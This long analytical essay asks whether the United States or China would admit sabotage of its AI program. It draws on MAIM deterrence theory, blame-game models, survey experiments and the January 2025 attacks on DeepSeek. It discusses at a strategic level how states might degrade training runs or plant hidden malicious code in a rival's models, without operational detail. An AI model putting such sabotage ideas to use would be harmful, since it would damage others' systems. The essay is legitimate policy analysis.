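# Would the United States or China admit sabotage of its AI effort?

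## What sabotage of an AI program is, and what counts as admitting it

Sabotage of an AI program is a deliberate act that damages, delays or degrades a country's work on advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead that work, and since early 2025 analysts, most of them American, have publicly debated whether one would sabotage the other to stop it from getting too far ahead. They have written much less about what the victim would say afterward. The company or government attacked could announce the sabotage, blame an accident, complain privately to the attacker or say nothing.

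A saboteur could target several parts of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and everything that produces them. Production starts with specialized chips, which companies install by the thousands in data centers. The largest data centers need gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of a big power station. Developers use the chips for training runs, the weeks or months of computation that make a model out of data. The product is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A few thousand researchers and engineers hold much of the remaining know-how. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* draws the boundary wider, to include makers of gas turbines and telecom equipment.

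In the United States, private companies own nearly all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on machines owned by cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, while Google and Meta build their own data centers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan fabricate and package most of them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats this dependence as a security vulnerability. China's best-known models also come from private companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, but the Chinese state owns the electricity grid and the big telecom operators, which run many data centers, and it directly backs national supercomputing centers. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) described a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications.

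Ownership affects who learns of sabotage first. In America the victim would almost certainly be a company, and the government would have to learn what had happened from that company or from its own spies. In China a state body may own the damaged equipment. Some American capacity may also end up abroad. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A host government would know about an attack on its soil and have its own reasons to disclose it or keep it quiet.

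### Sabotage, theft and bad luck

An intruder in an AI data center can do different kinds of harm. Brookings distinguishes theft of weights and other secrets, sabotage of equipment or software, and covert access that lets an outsider watch or manipulate a system. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) accuses China of theft and sabotage and lists distillation separately. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy some of the other model's abilities without a break-in.

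What a victim has left after an attack helps predict what it will say. If a spy copies a lab's weights or a rival distills its model, the lab still has the model and can carry on as though nothing had happened. If sabotage ruins a training run, the lab falls behind schedule, and customers, investors or ministers will eventually ask why. Sabotage is therefore usually harder to keep secret than theft. The exception is slow degradation, which makes a model slightly worse than its makers had hoped, because outsiders don't know how good it was supposed to be.

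Covert access is hard to classify under this scheme because the same foothold can be used for spying or sabotage, and until someone uses it, there may be no fact about which it is. A victim who finds a foothold can announce the discovery without admitting any loss.

Accidents are even harder to distinguish from sabotage, because the evidence can look identical. Large computing clusters break down on their own because chips fail, cooling fails, and code contains mistakes. Engineers have to rule out all of these causes before they can blame an attack for a ruined run, and they may never manage it. An accident story, meaning a public admission of a setback that attributes it to a fault, a fire or bad luck, can therefore be a lie, a guess or an honest error.

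### Why a state might try it

The theory that put sabotage on the agenda comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argued that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, using anything from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to open military strikes on data centers. They thought this already described the situation among the AI powers.

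Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make its first owner strong enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. A rival who believes this would rather risk war than submit. The leader, seeing that, would rather agree to slow down than fight, so both sides hold back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put most weight on one trigger, which they call an intelligence recursion. This is AI research that runs with no humans in the loop, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

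They also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most labs is lax. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described a 2025 report that similarly concluded that relatively cheap attacks could damage top sites.

The critics mostly doubt that any of this would produce stability. Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, its origin is clear and retaliation will almost certainly reach its target. AI progress has no comparably clear threshold. An attacker can imitate someone else's methods, and the victim can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. The saboteur also risks retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear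 response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, also questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could misread ordinary activity and attack without cause.

In what may be the most awkward objection, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is wrecked, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. It can make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. That seems right, though it is a more modest claim than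 that the threat would lead to mutual restraint.

Rehman's co-authors on that critique, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have also written about ways to make sabotage matter less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also looks to resilience. The owner of a program that recovers quickly would presumably have less to hide.

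These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a way to keep peace more than they weaken its warning that someone may try sabotage. MIRI accepts that states will act if a rival races ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one of their four scenarios, and think the threat alone might slow AI development. Their scenario depends on an odd level of security, tight enough to keep criminals and terrorists away from the models but loose enough for rival governments to get in.

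A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently from someone who helped propose MAIM, suggests that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a kind of maiming too, since it narrows the gap between the two states. That definition makes sense for measuring relative power, but it is less useful for forecasting disclosure, because the lab still has its model and doesn't have to explain a missing one.

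By the summer of 2026 the discussion had reached mainstream Washington. On August 27 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). *Superpowers and AGI* traces the US-China rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, through four phases: both states pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and both have it. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, doesn't accept that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which is much of MAIM's first premise. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Even so, he advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

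The body of the report goes further than that summary. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader by infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes judges that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers bombing data centers. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless and that Chinese state media likened armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism. A government whose media have already likened such attacks to terrorism might find it awkward to announce that it had suffered one and then do nothing.

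### The public record so far

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state sabotaged a frontier training run. The literature on MAIM doesn't rely on a past case either. Wildeford and Delaney describe the attacks as theoretical, and Hendrycks and Khoja base their argument on what states can do. ByteDance confirmed interference with its model training in 2024, but it blamed an intern.

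The closest case to state sabotage of an AI program is a physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, and Amazon confirmed it. Brookings treats the strikes as proof that data centers have become targets in regional wars. However, the strikes hit cloud sites, and Brookings doesn't report any lost training runs.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence because outsiders can't distinguish between its possible explanations. Perhaps nobody has tried, which would be unsurprising while the American lead is a matter of months and neither side thinks the other is close to domination. Or perhaps someone has tried, and the victim either mistook the sabotage for a fault or recognized it and kept quiet.

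### Four statements and the people who make them

"Did they admit it?" runs together several questions. A victim can make four separate statements, and can make some without the others:

- There was a setback. ("The new model will be late.")
- It was deliberate. ("Someone interfered with our systems.")
- This actor did it. ("The intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service.")
- This was the damage. ("We lost six weeks of training.")

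Acknowledgment, in the strict sense, is a public statement by the victim that a deliberate attack caused a setback. Naming the culprit is attribution, and a victim can acknowledge an attack for years without doing so. Describing the damage is also separate. After the March strikes, Amazon gave a fairly specific account of structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media explained why Iran had chosen the Bahrain site, which Amazon had no need to do.

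A government can announce that a named enemy attacked a lab and that the attack failed. It then makes the second and third statements but denies the first. Such an announcement does the government little harm, so it should not count as evidence that the same government would admit a successful attack.

Who makes the statement matters just as much. A company can describe its own systems with authority, but it can't commit its government to a view of who was responsible or to any response. A foreign ministry or the White House can do both, so its statements carry more weight and usually come later. State media fall in between. An accusation in a Chinese state newspaper shows what the authorities are willing to have printed, but the foreign ministry can still decline to repeat it. If an anonymous official tells a reporter that a foreign intelligence service wrecked a training run, the public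 may well learn the truth, but this is exposure rather than admission because an anonymous statement doesn't commit the government.

In a hard hypothetical case, a leading lab postpones its next model by three months and cites "infrastructure problems". The lab has made the first statement and none of the others. Usually the phrase would refer to ordinary problems. Brookings lists slow grid connections, permitting delays and short supplies of key components among the common troubles of American data centers, and an observer who suspected sabotage behind every late model would nearly always be wrong. But the phrase would also be true if an attacker had destroyed the infrastructure. Whether it is an accident story depends on what the lab knew when it chose the words and whether it meant people to think there had been a fault.

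Suppose that two weeks later a newspaper quotes an unnamed official who blames China, while the lab declines to comment. There is now an accusation but still no acknowledgment. Suppose the lab then tells its investors that "unauthorized interference" contributed to the delay. The company has now acknowledged sabotage, but it has blamed no one and said almost nothing about the damage. If the White House names China a year later, the attribution dates from then. Whether America has admitted sabotage has a different answer at each stage, so a forecast has to specify which statement it means, from whom and by when.

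The distinctions matter because silence changes what an attack can achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of losing a project can deter a government whoever might cause the loss. That holds for a government that already believes in the risk. But a hidden attack proves the risk only to the victim, and not even to the victim if its engineers blame a bad batch of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use milder interference to signal alarm, which fails if the victim mistakes the interference for a breakdown. A third country deciding whether to join the race would learn nothing from such interference either.

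Publicity has the opposite danger, because a president who tells the country that China has wrecked an American lab will have to say how the United States will respond. A Chinese leader who accused Washington would face the same demand. Stokes's guess that cyber sabotage might not bring large-scale retaliation is most plausible when the victim keeps the attack secret.

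## Why a victim speaks or stays silent

An attacker and its victim often both want to keep a clash secret. The political scientist Austin Carson developed this idea in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of covert fighting between major powers. Leaders in a limited conflict fear that an angry public will push them into a bigger one, so each side keeps quiet about what both know. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American leaders knew but didn't tell the public, which might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union.

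Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, review why this might work. Secrecy lets the victim save face, because nobody expects a government to answer an attack it doesn't seem to know about. An attacker who hides also shows that the attack wasn't meant as a public dare. They compare the victim to a professor who forbids outside reading in class. The professor can ignore a student who glances at a phone, since the professor may not have seen it, but a student who holds up a newspaper is much harder to ignore. Similarly, a government can pretend not to have noticed a corrupted training run more easily than a missile strike on a data center, but it loses that option if it announces the sabotage.

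The comparison with Korea is limited because soldiers and intelligence officers kept that secret, under strict rules. At an American lab, civilian engineers would probably be the first to discover a ruined training run, and engineers move between rival companies. Silence also gives the attacker no reason to stop, which is easy to overlook when explaining silence as a way to save face.

### When naming the attacker pays

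*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal model of the victim's choice, called the blame game. One player decides whether to attack. An attack benefits the attacker and harms the victim, who then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly.

Whether a victim gains from naming its attacker depends on whether the attacker is "vulnerable" to blame. A vulnerable attacker suffers when named, perhaps because the victim can hit back or because exposure would hurt the attacker's standing abroad. Naming an invulnerable attacker harms only the victim, which may look powerless or face punishment from the attacker for speaking. Silence also hurts the victim, mostly through public outcry. Some victims know which kind of attacker they face, and others have to guess.

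A victim who knows that the attacker is vulnerable always blames it. A victim who knows that the attacker is invulnerable makes the accusation only if silence would cost more than a futile accusation. A victim who has to guess should accuse if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is higher than

(cost of a futile accusation − cost of silence) ÷ (gain from an effective accusation + cost of a futile accusation).

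Suppose the victim values a futile accusation at −4, silence at −1 and an effective accusation at 2. It should then accuse if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If newspapers find out and the outcry lowers the value of silence to −3, the probability needed to justify accusing drops from one half to one sixth. A government should then accuse even if it is very unsure whether the accusation will hurt the attacker.

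Edwards and colleagues apply the model to several real cases. Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, and Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. China halted exports of rare earths, which Japanese electronics makers needed, to press Japan to release a fishing captain, and Japan didn't accuse China directly. In both cases the victim probably knew who was responsible and had no good way to respond, so an accusation would have shown its weakness. Iran also didn't immediately blame anyone for Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked its nuclear program.

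The United States behaved differently in 2016, after Russian hackers stole and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee. It was slow to blame Russia but eventually did, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have much effect on Moscow. On this reading, public anger had made silence worse than a futile accusation.

These cases fit the model, but its designers chose them and interpreted them after the fact. They also concede that policymakers would struggle to estimate the model's quantities in advance. Syria had another reason to stay silent, which the model omits, because complaining about the strike would have meant explaining what Israel had hit. A government running a secret military AI project would have the same problem.

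In the model, a government that boasts about its ability to trace hackers makes its own silence and inaction look worse, because everyone then believes it knows who attacked it. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution. A smaller gain from attacking or a larger loss from being blamed deters attackers.

A state that believes its rival is about to achieve permanent dominance through AI could gain more from stopping it than it would lose from being named. The United States and China also each have data centers that the other could attack, which makes both more vulnerable to a response in kind than a thief with few secrets of its own. When the attacker is vulnerable but would gain more from the attack than it would lose from punishment, and the victim knows this, the model predicts that the attacker will strike and the victim will openly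 blame it.

That prediction relies on the blame game's assumption that a victim always gains by naming a vulnerable attacker, which Carson's work calls into question. A government could hit back effectively against another nuclear power and still end up worse off after the next round of retaliation. The model is also of little help with attacks that nobody outside the victim's organization has noticed. If the public doesn't know that a training run failed, there is no outcry, and the victim loses nothing by staying silent until someone leaks the failure.

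### How strongly the public wants revenge

Researchers have used survey experiments to measure retaliation pressure, the demand to hit back once an attack is public. They randomly assign people slightly different stories about an attack and compare their answers.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, when the government identified the culprit and how certain the government was. As they expected, covertness mattered most. Slow discovery and doubtful attribution reduced support for retaliation against both cyber and physical attacks. The scale of the attack made no detectable difference, and support for retaliation was high throughout.

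If that holds for AI, a victim can do little to calm the public by playing down the damage, but more by waiting and sounding unsure. An announcement in November that a lab had "probably" suffered foreign interference in February should create far less pressure than a confident accusation made the week of the attack. In other surveys that Hedgecock and Sukin cite, casualties increased support for retaliation, so the result about scale may not extend to attacks that kill people, though corrupting a training run usually wouldn't.

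An attacker's denial can also reduce public support for escalation, even when the evidence contradicts it. In three experiments with representative samples of the American public, Bloch and McManus described an attack by Iran or Qatar on American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. Every respondent saw evidence that the country was responsible, but some read that it had claimed responsibility and others that it had denied it. In the first experiment, with about 950 respondents, the denial lowered support for escalation by about 15 points on the survey's measure. Respondents who read the denial were less certain who was responsible, and they saw the attack as less insulting and less damaging to America's reputation.

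An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, which Bloch and McManus discuss, found no significant effect when Russia denied causing an explosion at a NATO base, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a government accused of sabotaging an AI lab would almost certainly deny it, and most of the evidence suggests that its denial would make it somewhat easier for the victim to respond mildly.

Soldiers may react differently from civilians. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia with casualties of four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either cyber means or armed force. When the attack was easier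 to deny, cadets were more likely to escalate but chose less intense responses.

The way the researchers scored answers may partly explain the finding about escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it went beyond the original attack, for example by answering a cyberattack with armed force or by striking a sponsor instead of its proxy. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had few ways to escalate, because armed force against Iran was already among the most severe options offered. The finding about intensity seems more useful here, because it suggests that an American government that admitted covert sabotage would face demands to respond, though probably with something well short of war.

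In the cadet survey, 141 of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor guessed that a state was backing them. Iran was the most common guess, with 44, but 29 cadets picked China, even though the attack was in Somalia. If the White House admitted sabotage at an American AI lab without naming the attacker, the public would probably still come up with a suspect.

#### Chinese opinion

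Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but research suggests that they can still lose public support by backing down. Li and Chen (2018) ran survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval when the government didn't carry out its threats or commitments. They also found that respondents worried about China's international reputation and that citizens had several channels for expressing their disapproval.

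*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out.

These results suggest that the wording of an accusation matters a lot for Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesman who accused the United States of sabotage and promised unspecified "consequences" might win approval at home at little risk, but promising to strike back by a particular date would be dangerous. Neither study covered attacks on technology companies, and respondents may feel more strongly about islands than about chips, so this is a guess about the direction of the effect, not its size.

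Vague outrage is hard for Washington to interpret. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that outsiders can read state-led nationalist anger as resolve, as a bluff or as an attempt to distract people from problems at home. An American official who saw angry editorials about a damaged Chinese data center might not be able to tell whether Beijing planned any further response.

### A simple decision rule

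A small calculation can illustrate the considerations so far. Its numbers are made up, and no one has estimated these quantities for a real attack.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Mobilization benefit: the money, support or looser rules a government gains from being seen as a victim | 2 |
| P | Prestige lost when people learn that the attack succeeded | 4 |
| R | Retaliation pressure | 3 |
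| I | Harm from what disclosure teaches the attacker | 1 |
| C | Extra cost of being caught hiding the attack | 3 |
| q | Exposure risk: the chance that outsiders find out anyway | unknown |

A victim who discloses gets V − P − R − I. A victim who hides the attack pays nothing if the secret holds. If it comes out, the victim loses prestige, faces retaliation pressure and pays for the concealment as well, so hiding is worth −q(P + R + C) on average. Disclosure is the better choice when

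V + qC > (1 − q)(P + R) + I.

With the example values, a victim that discloses the sabotage loses 6 for certain. A victim that hides it loses 10 if the secret comes out and nothing otherwise. The victim should therefore disclose if the chance of exposure is above 60 percent.

That assumes a victim gets no sympathy if its secret leaks. It might get some, because voters angry about a cover-up can also be angry at the foreign government that sabotaged the lab. If an exposed victim still gets the full mobilization benefit, the penalty for a leak is only 8 and the threshold rises to 75 percent, so a government that expects sympathy has more reason to risk secrecy.

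A vaguer admission, by contrast, lowers the threshold. Suppose the victim announces the sabotage early without naming anyone, and so faces retaliation pressure of 1 instead of 3, while a leak would name the attacker and bring the full 3. The harm from disclosure is then 4, and the threshold falls to 40 percent. The most practical lesson may be that a victim who is likely to be found out has good reason to admit the attack without naming the attacker, at least for a while, although the West Point guesses suggest that the public will supply some of the attribution.

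What disclosure teaches the attacker (I) deserves more attention than its example value of 1 suggests. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that a victim often can't justify an accusation without drawing attention to weaknesses it hasn't repaired or revealing how it detects intruders. If the proof came from a spy inside the attacking agency, I could be larger than everything else in the table. If I exceeds V + C, the rule favors silence even when exposure is certain, assuming the leak itself wouldn't reveal the spy.

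#### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is that the victim is several parties with different interests. A lab might lose customers by disclosing, while the president faces pressure to retaliate and an intelligence agency worries about its sources. The mobilization benefit might go to a different company that wants government money for security. Each could apply the rule sensibly to its own losses and gains and reach a different answer, and any of them could leak.

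The rule also treats q as fixed, when the victim can influence it. Telling fewer people lowers q. Claiming an accident may lower it too, because people stop asking questions once they have an explanation, but the claim turns concealment into a lie and so raises C. The timing of exposure also matters, because a chief executive may care a lot about a scandal this year and much less about one that a historian uncovers in 2050.

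A company deciding whether to disclose sabotage doesn't consider other labs, though they might benefit most. If its engineers describe how an intruder corrupted a training run, a competitor can check for the same thing. The company that discloses suffers most of the harm and gets little of this benefit, which is a reason to expect less disclosure than would be good for the country. Legal duties to report can increase disclosure.

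The attacker can also announce sabotage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs or merely claim that it had. The American government might then stop trusting its own models for sensitive work. A lab facing such a claim would have to say something, perhaps before it knew whether the claim was true.

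### Protesting in private

A government can accuse its attacker without telling the public. It could send an ambassador with evidence, use a channel between security officials, or raise the matter when leaders meet. Sukin and Hedgecock note that states can sometimes use private attribution to manage escalation, because it avoids stirring up hawks at home.

A private protest avoids most of the prestige loss and pressure to retaliate, as long as it stays private. But it gives up the mobilization benefit of going public, and a saboteur who learns that the victim has found one intrusion will hurry to hide the others. It can also make a later leak more embarrassing, because a government that negotiated quietly with the attacker can't claim that it didn't know. A private protest makes sense if the warning is likely enough to prevent another attack.

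President Obama later said that at a summit in September 2016 he had told Vladimir Putin in person to stop the Russian hacking. The American government publicly accused Russia a month later. A private protest can therefore lead to public disclosure as well as substitute for it. People outside government usually learn of a private protest only when an official decides to talk about it, so the public record will contain fewer of them than took place.

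The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and a Chinese partner institution held a series of video discussions about how each country views public accusations over cyber operations and how to reduce the unwelcome effects of making them. A dedicated government channel on AI, such as the one Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on at their May 2026 meeting, would be an obvious place to complain about sabotage, but it would help only if the officials on each end had authority to discuss secret operations. AI safety experts from two science ministries, for instance, would probably have nothing useful to say about who had broken into a data center.

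An American company would also need its government's help to protest privately. OpenAI can't summon the Chinese ambassador, so it would have to tell Washington what happened, and it would then no longer control whether the sabotage stayed secret. Chinese companies would have the same problem, and would be less able to object if Beijing chose to say nothing.

### Slowing down and citing safety

Sabotage might persuade a government to stop racing, and the government might be able to avoid the humiliation of admitting why. Delaney considers what would happen under MAIM if China attacked American AI development, and puts the probability that the United States would then back down at about 60 percent. It might refuse partly because giving in would look weak, but he notes that Washington could avoid looking weak by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

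Citing safety would be an unusually good cover story. It would be harder to disprove than a claimed accident, which engineers can check by looking for a broken machine or a fire. Many AI researchers have sincerely argued for slowing down on safety grounds, so a government that adopted their arguments would find respected people to defend the decision. The explanation might even be partly true, since signs of tampering in a model would give a lab an excellent safety reason not to release it.

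The attacker would have little reason to reveal the sabotage, because it would be getting what it wanted. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI development in return. The two governments could then announce a joint slowdown, say it was for the good of humanity, and never mention the sabotage. Carson describes similar cooperation, except that the two sides stay silent instead of signing a treaty.

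The cover story would be harder to keep up in the United States than in China. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity and says this fits China better. If one American lab slowed down and cited safety, its competitors might keep going and hire its staff. A national slowdown would need orders or an agreement covering several companies, whose executives would want to know the reason. Wall Street analysts would also ask why companies were leaving expensive chips idle.

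If people came to suspect that one slowdown had been a disguised surrender, they could suspect the next one too, which would hurt everyone who cares about honest safety decisions. At present, the stated reason for a slowdown is probably the true one, as it is for late models generally.

### How a promise to punish sabotage could backfire

Some American experts want the government to warn attackers in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, proposes a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of American AI. In the paper's interviews and workshop, people from industry, government and civil society placed such a strategy among the ten most important priorities for AI security. It would have a detailed, largely classified internal plan and a shorter public statement. Punishments for attackers could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

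The case for a public statement is that attackers now have to guess how Washington would respond to an attack on a privately owned lab, because it has made no clear commitment. In the blame game, a believable promise of punishment increases what the attacker loses by being named, which is one of the few things that can deter it. Delaney similarly expects that China would fear escalation more if the United States had publicly committed to a strong response.

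If an attack happens anyway, the promise makes it harder to admit. Before the promise, a president could admit that a lab had been sabotaged and say that the investigation was continuing. Afterward, reporters would ask when the sanctions were coming. In the example above, suppose the promise raises retaliation pressure from 3 to 5. The harm from disclosure is then 8, the harm from a leak is 12, and the exposure risk at which the victim should speak rises from 60 to 67 percent. A president who doesn't want to keep the promise can avoid breaking it by never admitting the attack.

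If an attacker thinks Washington would rather hide a covert attack than punish it, the promise deters only attacks that are too visible to hide. The attacker would then have a reason to choose slow corruption over an explosion. Slow corruption is safer for people nearby, but it makes the public record even less reliable.

But the promise could also encourage disclosure, because voters might judge a cover-up more harshly if its purpose was to escape a public commitment. If the promise also raises the penalty for concealment from 3 to 5, the total penalty after a leak is 14, and the threshold falls to 57 percent, slightly below where it started. Whether a promise makes governments more honest depends on how much people dislike concealment compared with inaction, and none of the experiments above measured that.

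Gekker and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that rigid public commitments could limit America's options or risk escalation, and that declaring AI systems to be strategic assets might draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are. They would keep the public statement deliberately vague. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vagueness, noting that no rival seems eager to find out exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

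A vague threat to retaliate makes an attack easier to admit, because nobody can say precisely what the government promised. It may also frighten the attacker less for the same reason. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that amounted to little, so Americans might dismiss a real one. A specific threat made privately could avoid some of this difficulty, because the attacker would know exactly what to expect and voters wouldn't know of a promise to hold the government to. If an attack came, the president could carry out the classified plan without telling the public why, perhaps by announcing sanctions on other grounds.

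## The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 reasons through a problem before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at much lower cost. On January 27, Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and President Trump called it a wake-up call, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's list of free apps.

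The same day, the chatbot stopped working properly. Claburn, who covered the outage for The Register, put its start at about 21:33 Chinese time, an hour before the New York stock market opened. DeepSeek's status page at first reported "degraded performance", according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*. About two and a half hours after the outage began, the company announced that its services had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks". *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS, gives the time of the announcement as 00:06 on January 28.

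DeepSeek also restricted new registrations, for a time accepting only Chinese phone numbers, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in, and the company soon reopened registration with a warning that it might be busy. DeepSeek acknowledged an attack but named no attacker, and The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reported that the company didn't reply when asked about the source.

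### Who blamed the United States

On January 29 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media channel affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, said that the attacks had begun on January 3 and came from the United States. It quoted a security expert: "All the attack IPs were recorded; all are from the US." (An IP address identifies a device or network on the internet.) Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025) traces part of this account to QAX, a Chinese security company also known as QiAnXin. The BBC couldn't verify that the attacks came from the United States, according to its report in Saudi Gazette, *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025). Accusations also went the other way that week, when the White House's AI adviser accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

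QAX's research unit, XLab, gave the state tabloid Global Times a fuller account the same day, in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). It mostly described distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a website so much traffic that real users can't get through. XLab saw suspicious requests on five days between January 3 and 13. Heavier but fairly simple DDoS attacks began on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1. On January 27 and 28 the attackers switched to requests that imitate normal users, which are harder to filter out. Early on January 28, someone also began guessing passwords on a large scale.

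If these dates are right, attackers had been targeting DeepSeek for more than three weeks before it said so publicly. Pandagle noted in *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* that DeepSeek's status page had shown a web outage on January 14 and trouble with R1 on January 26, and that the company marked both as resolved. Perhaps the early attacks were too weak to mention, but it looks as though DeepSeek started talking about attackers when its customers could see that something was wrong.

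The foreign ministry did not comment on the attacks, at least at first. At Mao Ning's press conference on January 27, 2025, it announced that it would hold no regular briefings from January 28 to February 4 because of the Spring Festival. Nobody raised the attacks at Lin Jian's press conference on February 5, the first after the holiday. At Guo Jiakun's press conference on February 6, a South Korean reporter asked about foreign bans on DeepSeek. Guo promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese companies but didn't mention any attack. The attacks didn't come up at Lin's press conference on February 7 either.

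Guo Jiakun's regular press conference on February 10 may be the most informative of these briefings. A reporter from China Daily, a state newspaper, asked about DeepSeek's success. Chinese state outlets often ask the questions that the ministry wants to answer, so Guo had an easy opportunity to accuse Washington. He instead praised China's progress in AI and complained in general terms about people who politicize technology.

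The ministry had been willing to make such accusations. Global Times' *Chinese FM urges US to stop wrongdoing after cyberattacks revealed* (2025) reports that on January 17, three days before R1 came out, Guo blamed the US government for cyberattacks on two Chinese technology companies. He was responding to reports by CNCERT, China's national center for computer emergencies. In the DeepSeek case, the public findings came from commercial security firms, which may have given the ministry too little evidence to accuse the US. The ministry was also calling for talks with Washington over new tariffs. The holiday, the thin evidence and the tariffs could each explain its silence, and one case isn't enough to tell which did.

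### What an American address can prove

Yuyuan Tantian's expert overstated what QAX had found. In the account XLab gave Global Times, only the password guessing came entirely from American addresses, and half of those were exit points of virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN passes a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so a person in Shanghai or Moscow can appear to be in California. XLab thought the VPNs might be related to DeepSeek's limits on foreign phone numbers. For one flood still under way on January 29, it listed sources in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. NSFOCUS, which also monitored the attacks, traced 20 percent of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17 percent to Britain and 9 percent to Australia.

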